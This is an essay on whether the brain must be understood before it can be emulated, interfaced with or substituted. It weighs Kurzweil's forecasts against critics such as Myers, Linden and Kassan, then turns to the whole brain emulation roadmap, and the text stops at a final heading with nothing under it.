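# Must the brain be understood before it can be replicated?

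## What the argument says and what its terms mean

The understanding-first argument is the claim that one must know how the brain works before one can replicate it or build something that works with it. Critics often use it against futurist forecasts. Some futurists, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect engineers to copy human brains into computers, match human intelligence in machines and connect living brains to electronics within a few decades. The critics reply that nobody knows how the brain works, so nobody can copy it or connect electronics to it. Futurists often answer that this ignorance does not matter. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, gave that answer to Allen, Microsoft's co-founder, arguing that scanning technology lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

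Both sides use "understand" and "build" loosely, and a good part of the disagreement comes from that. Sorting it out takes a little neuroscience.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

The basic working unit of the brain is the neuron, a cell that transmits information to other cells. BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012) describes a typical neuron as having a cell body, branching dendrites that receive messages, and an axon that carries electrical impulses away, sometimes for a metre or so. A synapse is the contact point between two neurons. At most synapses, a chemical called a neurotransmitter carries the signal across and excites or inhibits the receiving cell. According to DNALC, an education centre at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a cell that receives enough excitation fires its own impulse, called an action potential or "spike".

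The number of neurons in the human brain is uncertain by tens of billions. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from four brains, all male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reworked the statistics and found that the average, based on those four brains, could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five women's brains, gave 61 to 73 billion.

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice through an electron microscope and use software to trace every cell from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, which can take years. The largest connectome so far by number of neurons, presented in *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly,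 with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. A complete human connectome is still far off. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

A connectome made with electron microscopy also contains little information about which neurotransmitter a synapse uses or which ion channels (pores that let current through the cell's membrane) a neuron has. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that such molecular features determine how strong a connection is and how readily a cell fires. Two circuits with the same wiring diagram could therefore behave differently.

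Reverse engineering means working out how an existing product functions by studying it, usually to build another. Eliasmith, in *Building a Behaving Brain*, breaks it into steps: identify the components, find out how each one works, find out how they work together to produce the behaviour of the whole, then build something similar, which for a brain usually means a software simulation. On this definition, anyone who reverse-engineers the brain comes to understand it, though someone who merely duplicates it may not.

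### The premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Building a replica of a system, or a device that works with it, requires first understanding the system.
2. Nobody understands the brain.
3. So nobody can yet build a replica of the brain or a device that works with it.

Because of the word "yet", the argument does not rule out a replica in 2045 or 2100. To make a forecast, a critic has to add a claim about how slowly understanding grows.

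Scientists have defended versions of premise 1 for replicas and for devices. Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize for brain research, told the science magazine Nautilus that the major flaw of Europe's Human Brain Project was its plan to start a huge simulation without clear hypotheses. Having hypotheses is a weaker requirement than premise 1, because a hypothesis is only a guess about how something works, and a simulation is one way to test it. Ari Benjamin, then a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, defended the device version in remarks to the BBC that appear in Penn Today's *Elon Musk to show off working brain-hacking device*. He predicted that "our lack of basic understanding of how the brain works" would someday be a barrier for Neuralink, Musk's implant company, however many neurons it recorded from.

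Supporters of the second premise most often cite the worm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. Decades later, Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, told Nautilus that "we don't even understand" it. Confidence is even lower for the human brain. For *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a London neuroscience institute, asked twelve researchers the title question and filed three of the answers under "Never" and two under "Eventually!". Ehud Ahissar, who gave one of the two "Eventually!" answers, expected only a gradual "practical understanding" and thought full understanding impossible.

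### Three kinds of understanding

Someone who speaks no Finnish can copy a tape of a Finnish speech with a second tape machine. They need to know something about tape machines, such as the speed and the range of frequencies, but nothing about Finnish. Without the machine, they would have to write the speech down by ear. They still wouldn't need to know what the words mean, but they would need to know which features of the sound distinguish one word from another. Finnish distinguishes short vowels from long ones, so *tuli* means fire and *tuuli* means wind. A copyist who doesn't know that vowel length matters will write both words the same way and lose the difference. Someone else might listen to thousands of hours of Finnish and become good at guessing the next syllable without knowing what any of it is about, but answering the speaker requires knowing the language.

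Component-level understanding of a brain is knowing what its parts are and the rules by which they interact. System-level understanding is knowing what the whole brain computes and why its arrangement of parts produces that result. A person or a machine can be able to predict what a brain will do without having either kind of understanding.

Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of numerical weights, show how much the first two can differ. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its makers have a complete description of the network, including every weight and elementary operation. They understand the code that trained it, but they cannot explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing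 to the weights. In *What does it mean to understand the brain?* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2022), the neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey made a similar point about brains. He said that a supercomputer simulating every atom of a brain should in principle reproduce its activity accurately, "but we wouldn't understand anything", because the model would have far too many parameters.

Accurate prediction also doesn't require a correct explanation. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, give the example of Ptolemy, whose system of circles upon circles predicted the positions of the planets well but rested on a false theory of how planets move. They also cite AI models that learned from simulated orbits and predicted orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, which suggests that the models had not learned Newton's laws. Some scientists nevertheless equate understanding with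 prediction. Arjun Bharioke, one of the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's twelve, would be happy with good guesses about what a given neuron in a circuit will do next, and said that neuroscience lacks general rules even for that.

System-level understanding of the brain, in a form that a person could grasp, may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording note that three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well. They suspect that brains are more like Go. Temperature and pressure give a useful short description of a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Each neuron, by contrast, may be unique and may have a memory that reaches back to the animal's birth. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, and if premise 1 requires system-level understanding, then the brain can never be replicated, which is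 a much stronger conclusion than most critics want to draw.

The argument is valid only if "understand" has the same meaning in both premises. Premise 2 is most plausible when the word means system-level understanding, which hardly anyone thinks neuroscience has. Premise 1 is most plausible when it means component-level understanding, because it is hard to see how anyone could rebuild a brain in software without knowing what a synapse does. If we accept each premise only in its most plausible sense, "understand" means different things in the two premises, and the conclusion does not follow.

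That doesn't refute the argument, because researchers also know little about the brain's components. Megha Sehgal, who studies how the branches of single neurons process signals, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that researchers "barely understand how a single neuron computes information". If both premises use the component-level meaning, the argument may well be sound today, at least for replicas. But the obstacle is then mostly many missing measurements, which better instruments might supply without anyone having a theory of the whole brain.

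### Four things one might build

"Build" covers at least four projects.

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal interactions at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues contrast this with a simulation, which in their narrower sense only has to match outputs. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the aim as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it", so the two camps disagree most directly about emulation.

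A functional substitute is a machine that does what a brain does without copying how the brain does it. A pocket calculator, for example, does this for arithmetic. Some models, such as Eliasmith's Spaun, fall between a substitute and an emulation. Spaun's makers arranged its 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons to follow the known anatomy and function of about twenty brain areas. It looks at digits with one eye, draws with one arm and performs eight tasks. Spaun is also a fair example of the order of work that critics recommend, since its makers began with a theory of what each area contributes.

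A neural interface records from or stimulates a living nervous system. It replaces little or none of that system, and the brain still does most of the work. An article in The Conversation explains how most interfaces for movement operate. The user imagines moving an arm left or right while electrodes record, and engineers note which cells fire more for each direction. The device then counts each cell's spikes as votes for that cell's direction. This requires little more than prediction. The article expresses doubt that the method will extend to complex thought, so the argument could be wrong about devices that control cursors but right about devices for memory.

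The last project is grown tissue, which includes organoids, small three-dimensional pieces of tissue that are grown from stem cells and resemble part of an organ. The laboratory supplies cells, nutrients and chemical cues, and the cells assemble themselves. The growers need a recipe, much as the makers of a trained network do.

Pairing each of three kinds of understanding with each of four projects gives twelve versions of premise 1. Each cell of the table describes a finding that would count against one version.

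| Project | "You must first know the parts and their rules" | "You must first be able to predict its behaviour" | "You must first know the principles of the whole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation | A faithful copy whose makers let software infer the rules of neurons and synapses from data | A faithful copy whose behaviour nobody could forecast before running it | A faithful copy whose makers cannot say why its wiring produces its behaviour |
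| Functional substitute | A machine that matches people at a task, by makers who ignored neurons | The same, by makers who could not forecast what people or brains would do | The same, by makers who cannot explain how brains do the task |
| Neural interface | An implant that helps patients although its makers cannot identify the cells it touches | An implant that works because the user's brain adapts to signals nobody had modelled | An implant that restores movement or hearing without a theory of either |
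| Grown tissue | Working circuits in tissue whose growers cannot list its cell types | Tissue whose activity surprises its growers and still does the intended job | Tissue that does a brain region's job, with no account of how |

One clear success refutes the claim in a table cell. Failures are weaker evidence, because a project can fail for lack of data, computing power or money even when its makers understand a lot. A success in one row is little evidence about the other rows. For example, an implant that moves a cursor is no evidence that anyone can emulate a mouse's brain.

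The amount of understanding needed also depends on the builder's goal. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, told the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre that medical progress does not require a perfect model of the brain, and that a coarse description may be enough to design mostly effective therapies. Preserving a particular person's memories in software is a much more demanding goal.

### Feynman's blackboard

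People on the understanding-first side like to quote a sentence that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard at Caltech: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The Caltech Archives photograph *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988) shows the board. In Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology*, the biologist Christina Agapakis recounts how the sentence became a motto among synthetic biologists, who try to learn about living things by engineering them.

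Feynman's remark does not support premise 1. It means that whoever cannot create a thing does not understand it, or equivalently, that whoever understands a thing can create it. Premise 1 is the converse, that whoever can create a thing must already understand it. The converse does not follow, just as the fact that every lifeguard can swim does not make every swimmer a lifeguard. Taken literally, the remark is also doubtful, since astronomers understand a fair amount about stars and have never made one. Feynman was a theorist and may have meant something closer to working a result out from scratch.

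Neuroscientists disagree about whether being able to build a brain amounts to understanding it. Joe Paton told Cashin-Garbutt that the litmus test of having understood the brain is "can we build one?", though the result need not be an exact replica. Bharioke was not satisfied with the idea that making a replica amounts to understanding, because a person who understands a system can reason about what it will do next, and a replica does not give its owner that ability. Even if Paton is right, it does not follow that the understanding has to come first. Ahissar describes a loop in which researchers build something from a theory, see that it cannot work, fix the theory and build again, so that they come to understand the system while building it.

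Feynman's 1974 speech on "cargo cult science", which Nautilus' *What Would Richard Feynman Make of AI Today?* (2026) retells, is a better text for the critics to cite. After the Second World War, some South Pacific islanders built wooden runways and bamboo control towers and carved headphones out of wood, hoping the cargo planes would return. No planes landed. The islanders had copied what they could see, and carved headphones contain none of the parts that make a radio work. An exact duplicate of a radio would have picked up signals whoever made it. The story therefore shows that a copyist who cannot duplicate everything has to know which features are needed for the original to work, but not that a copyist needs a theory of radio. Researchers have not yet settled which features those are in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues count glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators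 (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond) and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) among the features whose importance researchers poorly understand.

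## What futurists promised and where critics found the gap

Kurzweil, the most famous of the futurists, agrees with the critics that a copyist has to know which features of the brain matter. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) grants that someone could in theory "upload" a brain, meaning scan it and run the result on a computer, without understanding its overall plan, but he writes that in practice this is "unlikely to work". Somebody has to find out, for example, whether a copy needs the position of every important molecule in a synapse or only the overall levels, and Kurzweil thinks that nobody can confirm the answer without a tested theory of how the brain operates. He therefore does not share Cannon's reply to Allen that scanning makes understanding unnecessary. He accepts something close to premise 1 for emulations, but expects premise 2, that nobody understands the brain,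 to stop being true by about 2030.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that capability grows exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. In 2005 he estimated that a computer would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what all the brain's regions do, and about 10¹⁹ to capture the details of one person's neurons and synapses. He expected supercomputers to reach the lower range by about 2010 and personal computers by about 2020.

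He called computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and considered the "software of intelligence" more critical. He expected scientists to obtain this software by reverse-engineering the brain. By his figures, the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of brain data were both doubling every year, and he thought working models followed soon after the data. One of his main examples was a program by the auditory researcher Lloyd Watts, who had turned findings about particular cell types and their connections into software that locates and identifies sounds in real time.

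The rest of the schedule followed from these trends. In the 2020s, tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would scan it from the inside, and scientists would have the tools to simulate the whole brain. By 2029, a simulation of human intelligence would pass the Turing test by convincing a judge in conversation that it was human. Uploading would succeed by the end of the 2030s.

Kurzweil thought the job manageable because a brain region is often simpler to describe than the neurons in it. The physics of a single transistor is complicated, but a few formulas describe a circuit of hundreds of transistors that multiplies two numbers. Simulating what a region does would likewise take about a thousandth of the computation needed to simulate every dendrite and synapse in it. Some of his colleagues expected a detailed understanding of the brain to take a century or more. He replied that they were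 assuming progress would continue at its present pace.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) predicted that scientists would reverse-engineer the principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years". He repeated the forecast at the 2010 Singularity Summit, giving a date of about 2030. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, has much the same schedule. In *We Are the Borg*, a review of the book in The American Scholar, Sam Kean notes that Kurzweil admits to having only a vague idea of how human cognition works, yet predicts that by the late 2030s human thinking "will be largely nonbiological".

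### A million lines of code

The sharpest attack on Kurzweil concerned his argument that the brain's design must be fairly simple because the genome is small. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the arithmetic from a press account of the 2010 talk. It goes like this:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits.
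2. At 8 bits to the byte, that is 750 million bytes. Kurzweil says about 800 million.
3. Much of the genome is repetitive. Compression that loses no information shrinks it to about 50 million bytes.
4. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
5. At 25 bytes a line, 25 million bytes is a million lines of code.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the compressed genome at between 30 and 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. He estimated that an adult brain contains around 10¹⁸ bits, roughly a billion times more. He attributed the difference to repetition, chance and experience. For instance, the genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and development repeats that pattern billions of times.

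Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, objected that the genome does not describe a brain. It codes for proteins and for the conditions under which cells make them, and a brain forms as hundreds of billions of cells respond to each other and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's program. Biologists could not work out what RHEB does from its sequence, so they had to alter one protein at a time and measure what happened to others. Myers concluded that getting from the genome to a brain would require simulating all of development.

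Myers reproduces Kurzweil's reply in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He said he had used the genome figure only to show that the brain's design could not be as complicated as people expecting trillions of lines of code thought. The 2005 book supports him on the second point, since its chapter on reverse engineering is about scanning brains and modelling their regions.

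Kurzweil wrote that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment. Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, replied that there is no brain before that interaction. The visual cortex needs input from the eyes to organise itself, and the language areas need exposure to language. Novella also doubted that one can describe a module once and then write "repeat a billion times", because each copy has its own connections to other regions and to the body.

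Kurzweil and Myers are each partly right about the information theory. By one standard technical definition, the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few lines of code can print a trillion digits of pi, so those digits contain hardly more information than the code. By this definition, interactions that follow fixed rules add no information, though Myers wrote that the interactions of development "add progressively more information". Only chance and outside input can add information, and Novella's examples show that a good deal comes from outside.

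The short program in Kurzweil's argument is the genome together with the laws of chemistry, and running it would mean simulating the chemistry of every cell from conception onwards. A program that anyone could run would have to leave out most of that chemistry, and its author would have to know which parts can be safely omitted. Short programs can also be very hard to find. A short program can generate the digits of pi, for example, but they look random to anyone who doesn't know where they came from. So even if Kurzweil is right about the program's size, it does not follow that anyone will find it by 2030.

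In a second analogy, Myers pointed out that a perfect emulator of an Intel chip doesn't come with the video game *Halo*. Someone has to supply the game separately, and there is no ready-made human equivalent to supply. Kurzweil has a partial answer, because children acquire their software by growing up. An emulated infant brain might do the same if its makers got the learning rules right and gave it a body and a world. But it would be a new individual rather than a copy of an existing person, and its makers might understand its brain no better than parents understand their child's.

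### Data and insight

In *The Singularity is Far* (2011), Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, located the gap in Kurzweil's case more exactly than Myers did. Linden accepts that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system and that processors, microscopes, scanners and sequencing machines have improved exponentially, but disputes that understanding therefore grows exponentially too. Linden writes that Kurzweil is "conflating biological data collection with biological insight".

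Genetics is the main example. Sequencing became exponentially faster and cheaper, but nobody could look at the finished human genome and see how a fertilised egg becomes a newborn. Linden credits slow, small-scale work for most of the real breakthroughs, such as the finding that chemical tags on DNA can silence genes. The Allen Brain Atlas, which maps where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain, has been a wonderful tool but has led to few sudden insights.

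Kurzweil's argument therefore also needs the premise that each new batch of data yields about as much understanding, for its size, as the last. Linden's examples count against that premise, and Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, offer a reason it might be false. They describe a "complexity brake," meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. The genome project did not have this problem, since, as Novella points out, the last tenth of the genome was no harder to decode than the first.

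The time needed to understand the brain depends heavily on how quickly the problem gets harder. Suppose that research capacity doubles every year and that each percentage point of understanding requires *k* times as much capacity as the one before. Understanding then grows linearly, by ln 2 / ln *k* points a year. Novella suggests, purely as an illustration, that each point might be ten times harder than the last. At that rate, scientists would gain about 0.3 points a year and need some 330 years to go from no understanding to complete understanding. If each point were only 10% harder than the last, the same growth in capacity would give them about 7 points a year, and they would finish in 14 years. Nobody has measured *k* for neuroscience, and understanding may not be measurable in percentage points at all.

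This makes the critics' claims about pace as hard to check as Kurzweil's. Myers complained, fairly, that Kurzweil had no measure of how much people know about the brain or how much they need to know. Linden has no such measure either, so his description of progress as "linear" is an experienced researcher's impression. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* makes the same criticism of Allen and Greaves, that qualitative claims about slow progress and a long way to go are not enough to tell whether scientists will miss a particular date.

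Apparent limits on progress can also be temporary. In 2010, Novella used speech recognition as his example of a technology with diminishing returns. Within a few years, engineers were training large neural networks on recorded speech, and accuracy rose quickly.

### Becker's circle

Becker (2025), in the book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, reports that brain scanners did not improve on the schedule futurists had promised. According to the chapter, the best noninvasive scans of living human brains in 2024 were not appreciably sharper than those of 2000. If resolution had doubled every year from 2005, scanners in 2024 would have been about 500,000 times sharper than in 2005.

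Kurzweil said in 2024 that safety concerns had delayed brain-computer interfaces, a related technology, because testing devices on living people is risky. He suggested that computers might soon simulate the brain well enough for engineers to develop scanners and interfaces without live human subjects. Becker objects that this is circular, because engineers need the scanners to build the simulation.

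Engineers could partly avoid this circularity by building a crude simulation from today's data, using it to design a somewhat better scanner, and repeating the process. They can also get some of the data from dead tissue, as the makers of connectomes do. But a simulation can replace trials on people only if it is accurate about what those trials would have revealed, and somebody has to check that against living brains. Kurzweil's proposal might reduce the number of risky tests, but it can't eliminate them, so it gives little reason to expect the scanners soon.

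Kurzweil's 2005 book has a similar difficulty because it relies on a simulation passing the Turing test to confirm the theory of the brain needed to make a copy. Chatbots can now pass for human in typed conversation, though their makers did not model them on any theory of the brain. Passing the test therefore doesn't confirm such a theory, and Kurzweil needs another way to find out which details a copy can leave out.

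### From "we don't know how" to "it can't be done"

Critics need more than present ignorance to conclude that nobody will ever build a brain. The computer scientist Peter Kassan comes closest to drawing that conclusion. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, published in Skeptic magazine, Kassan (2006) argued that neuroscience has no unifying theory, so "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it", and called human-level artificial intelligence a mirage.

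Part of Kassan's case is an estimate of how long a brain simulation program would be. Kassan counts about 10¹⁵ synapses in the human cortex. If each needed a single line of code, the program would be 25 million times longer than Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. At the usual rate of programming errors it would contain 20 trillion mistakes, and the chance of finishing it would be "effectively zero". But synapses don't each need their own line of code. A simulator can apply the same few equations to every synapse and look up different values for each, so the program can be short even if the table of values is enormous. Kassan concedes that this is conceivable but calls the distinction between program and data unimportant, even though the estimate of programming errors depends heavily on it.

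The objection based on the enormous table is stronger. Kassan's sources estimated that each synapse would require between ten thousand and several million numbers, and nobody had a realistic model of even one synapse. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats a related analogy from Allen and Greaves, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because one also has to know how the parts work together. These are strong arguments against emulation, and they call for an understanding of the brain's components, but they don't show that anyone needs a theory of the whole brain.

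Myers asks for much more, writing that nobody will simulate a whole brain without knowing "precisely and in complete detail" how RHEB and every other protein in the brain work. That would be true only if every detail of every protein affected what the brain does. Kurzweil's transistor example is a fair reply, since engineers model circuits accurately without the full physics of each transistor. But they can do so because they know which properties of a transistor affect the circuit, and researchers don't yet know all the properties of neurons that affect the brain in the same way.

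The second half of Kassan's article covers attempts to reach human-level intelligence without copying the brain, and the inference from ignorance did worst here. Kassan borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit "because they advocated violence" or "because they feared violence", and a reader has to work out who "they" are. Kassan argued that no program could do this without a store of knowledge about committees, marches and so on, and described the failure of CYC, whose staff had spent two decades typing in such knowledge by hand. The criticism of CYC was sound, but Kassan concluded from the failure of one method that the goal was out of reach. Language models now routinely resolve sentences like Winograd's, using what they have picked up from ordinary text.

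Kean's review also reports that in the autumn of 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a cognitive scientist at MIT, predicted that computers able to interpret images on their own were at least 20 years away. Google released such a program a month later. Although Poggio knew the field as well as almost anyone, he had no way of knowing how near the solution was.

Kassan's closing comparison with aviation has a different flaw. Kassan wrote that fifty years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, jets had been invented and airlines circled the world, while fifty years of artificial intelligence had yielded only "promises and failures". But Kassan counts aviation's fifty years from its first success, which followed centuries of failed attempts, and artificial intelligence's from its first research proposal.

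W. French Anderson, a critic whom Kurzweil quotes, makes a neater case for understanding. He imagines a bright boy who takes a watch apart and may even get it working again, but damages it when he tries to improve it because he doesn't know the calculations behind the springs. The story supports the claim that people who want to enhance brains need to understand them. It gives less support to premise 1 as applied to replicas, since the boy reassembles the watch without knowing those calculations.

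Most of the critics object to Kurzweil's timetable, not to the principle. Linden thinks scientists will eventually solve the brain's mysteries. Novella expects an artificial brain one day but would not guess when. Allen and Greaves "suppose this kind of singularity might one day occur". Myers expects the work to be long and hard.

Becker collects some objections that sound more fundamental, but they don't rule out an emulation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that people have compared the brain to a hydraulic machine, a telephone exchange and a computer in turn, and sees no reason why the latest comparison should last. But computers can simulate things that aren't computers, such as the weather. Matthew Cobb, a zoologist and historian of science, stresses that brains develop in constant interaction with a body and its surroundings. If a brain needs these, the makers of an emulation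 would have to simulate them too, which makes the job larger. Cobb estimates that the singularity will remain science fiction for decades or centuries.

Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist whom Becker interviewed, thinks futurists move too easily from "nothing forbids it" to "we can do it if we try hard enough". He also raises a moral objection to learning by trial and error. If an almost correct emulation could feel anything, its makers might create thousands of suffering minds on the way to a correct one.

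### The forecasts in late 2026

Several of the dates have now passed or are close.

| Kurzweil's forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second | About 2010 | Met: the fastest machine passed 10¹⁵ in 2008 and 10¹⁶ in 2011 |
| Personal computers reach the same range | About 2020 | Met only at the low end, with a powerful graphics card |
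| Scanner resolution doubles every year | Continuing from 2005 | Missed for living human brains, according to Becker |
| Scientists know the working principles of several hundred brain regions | 2026 | Missed |
| Robots in the capillaries scan the brain from inside | Late 2020s | No such device exists |
| A simulation of human intelligence passes the Turing test | 2029 | Chatbots pass typed versions, but none of them simulates a brain |
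| Uploading of a human brain | End of the 2030s | The largest connectome, a fruit fly's, has about 1/500,000 as many neurons as a human brain |

Together, the first and fourth rows are the best evidence for Linden's side. Supercomputers reached the speed that Kurzweil thought sufficient for a functional copy of the brain, and by Becker's account the fastest now exceed it a hundredfold, but no functional copy followed. Kurzweil could answer that he always said hardware was not enough. He may also have set the figure too low. Becker cites a 2008 study, co-written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which suggested that the brain's computing power could be ten million times greater than even Kurzweil's figure for uploading.

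The 2010 version of Kurzweil's forecast runs to about 2030, so nobody can judge it yet, and its wording may make it impossible to judge at all. Kurzweil promised an understanding of the brain's "basic" principles, and Novella remarked that one could claim to have reached that goal at any point, including 2010.

Overall, Kurzweil's predictions about machines have been much more accurate than his predictions about brains. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human champion at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. Artificial intelligence has since advanced about as fast as he expected. In 2005 he thought that reverse-engineering the brain would supply much of the software, but engineers developed it largely by training networks on data. The study of the brain fell behind his schedule.

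Unlike the futurists, the critics have been more accurate about biology than about artificial intelligence. Myers predicted in 2010 that by 2020 nobody would be able to feed an unknown protein's sequence into a computer and get a complete account of its functions. He was right, and it still can't be done, although programs can now predict the folded shapes of most proteins. Allen and Greaves thought that building an equivalent of the brain from scratch was unlikely by 2045, partly because artificial intelligence research did not seem to be speeding up. Brooks, whom Becker quotes with approval, warned in 2024 that another "AI winter", a long stretch of stalled progress, might be just around the corner, but none has come in the two years since.

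## Theoretical arguments about copying without understanding

Disputes about dates don't settle whether anyone could copy a brain without understanding it, even in principle. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, makes the fullest case that someone could.

### Parts and rules

Sandberg and Bostrom think that an emulator needs a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Knowing why a piece of cortex is organised a certain way is "logically separate" from knowing how it is organised and how it responds to signals. For example, suppose the brain combines separate features into one concept by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If the rhythm arises from the properties of the neurons and their connections, a correct model of these will produce the rhythm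 too, even if its makers don't know about it.

A footnote in the roadmap puts this into equations. A system has a state *x*, which changes at each step by a rule *f* that also takes in the input *I*. A second rule, *g*, turns the state into an output *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

An emulation of this system must follow the same rule *f*, though its states may be labelled differently, whereas a simulation only has to match the system's outputs within some tolerance.

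The difficulty is in choosing *x*. If the copyist's list of quantities leaves out something that affects what happens next, such as the level of a hormone, the same *x* will sometimes lead to different next states, and no rule *f* can be right. So the copyist needs to know what belongs on the list before looking for the rules.

The roadmap deals with this through a set of assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom state openly:

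- **Computability.** A computer can calculate everything about brain activity that affects behaviour.
- **Non-organicism.** Knowing the parts and their interactions is enough, without a total understanding of the brain.
- **Scale separation.** Somewhere between the atom and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which nothing needs copying.
- **Component tractability.** People can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them accurately.
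- **Simulation tractability.** Some computer that people could actually build can run the result.
- **Brain-centredness.** The model needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it.

Non-organicism is just the denial of the system-level form of the understanding-first argument. The roadmap therefore offers a hypothesis, not proof that the critics are wrong, and suggests that attempts at emulation would test the hypothesis.

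The assumption that bears most directly on what to copy is scale separation, meaning that the brain has a level that can be modelled without the finer detail beneath it. A computer has such a level because a logic operation gives the same result whether the current in a wire is slightly high or low, so an emulator of an old games console can ignore the currents. Turbulent water has no such level because small eddies affect large ones, and a model that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain also lacked one. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision, so small disturbances in a brain can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour.

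In an informal poll at the workshop, most experts expected the level to fall between models of spiking neurons and the finer detail of concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, a range that includes ion channels and voltages. Two participants hoped a coarser level would be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes.

### A brain without a designer

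Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, doubts that brains have separable levels. Computers have them because engineers design them that way. Transistors make up logic gates, logic gates make up a processor, and the processor runs programs. An engineer can explain any one level without mentioning the others, and can replace the hardware without changing what the program does.

Schulman agrees that copying without understanding works for a machine of this kind. A person could alphabetize a shelf of books by following a long list of instructions, each about as simple as "decide if these two numbers are equal", and never find out that the numbers stood for books.

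Nobody designed the brain. Psychology and chemistry are two ways of describing it, and Schulman sees no reason to expect that a copyist can keep what one describes and discard what the other describes. Chemical imbalances disturb thought, and changes in the mind change the brain. Schulman calls this a "tangled hierarchy" and concludes that a copyist would have to reproduce every level that affects the mind or is affected by it.

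I'll-effects of a drug on thought, however, are not evidence that the levels never end.

Drug effects show that a model has to include the drug's concentration in some form, so it needs finer detail, though it can still leave some detail out. High-level changes in a computer also involve low-level ones, since opening a file switches transistors. Kurzweil replies to this sort of objection that having to model the brain at a lower level than expected would delay the project by only a decade or two. That seems too confident, because each finer level of detail also adds quantities that somebody has to measure in a real brain.

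Schulman's point about accuracy is harder to answer. The philosopher Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that had the same inputs and outputs. But neurons don't come with specifications, so engineers would have to work out each neuron's behaviour by watching it, and they could never be certain they had seen everything it does. Even a small error rate in the chips could matter. A processor that carries out 99.9% of its instructions correctly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a mistake, and almost no chance of getting through 10,000.

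Brains tolerate small errors better than processors do, because their own parts are noisy. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if a model's errors were smaller than this noise, its behaviour would be practically indistinguishable from something the original brain might have done. This argument is stronger for random errors, which tend to cancel, than for errors that all go in the same direction, such as making every inhibitory synapse slightly too weak.

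In a blog post for The New Atlantis, Schulman answers the argument from noise by saying that nobody knows which low-level details are noise. The post is about an IBM simulation that reporters had called a cat brain. The simulation left out nearly everything below the level of the neuron, and Schulman complains that its makers gave no reason to think the omissions were harmless.

### The claim that no adequate model can exist

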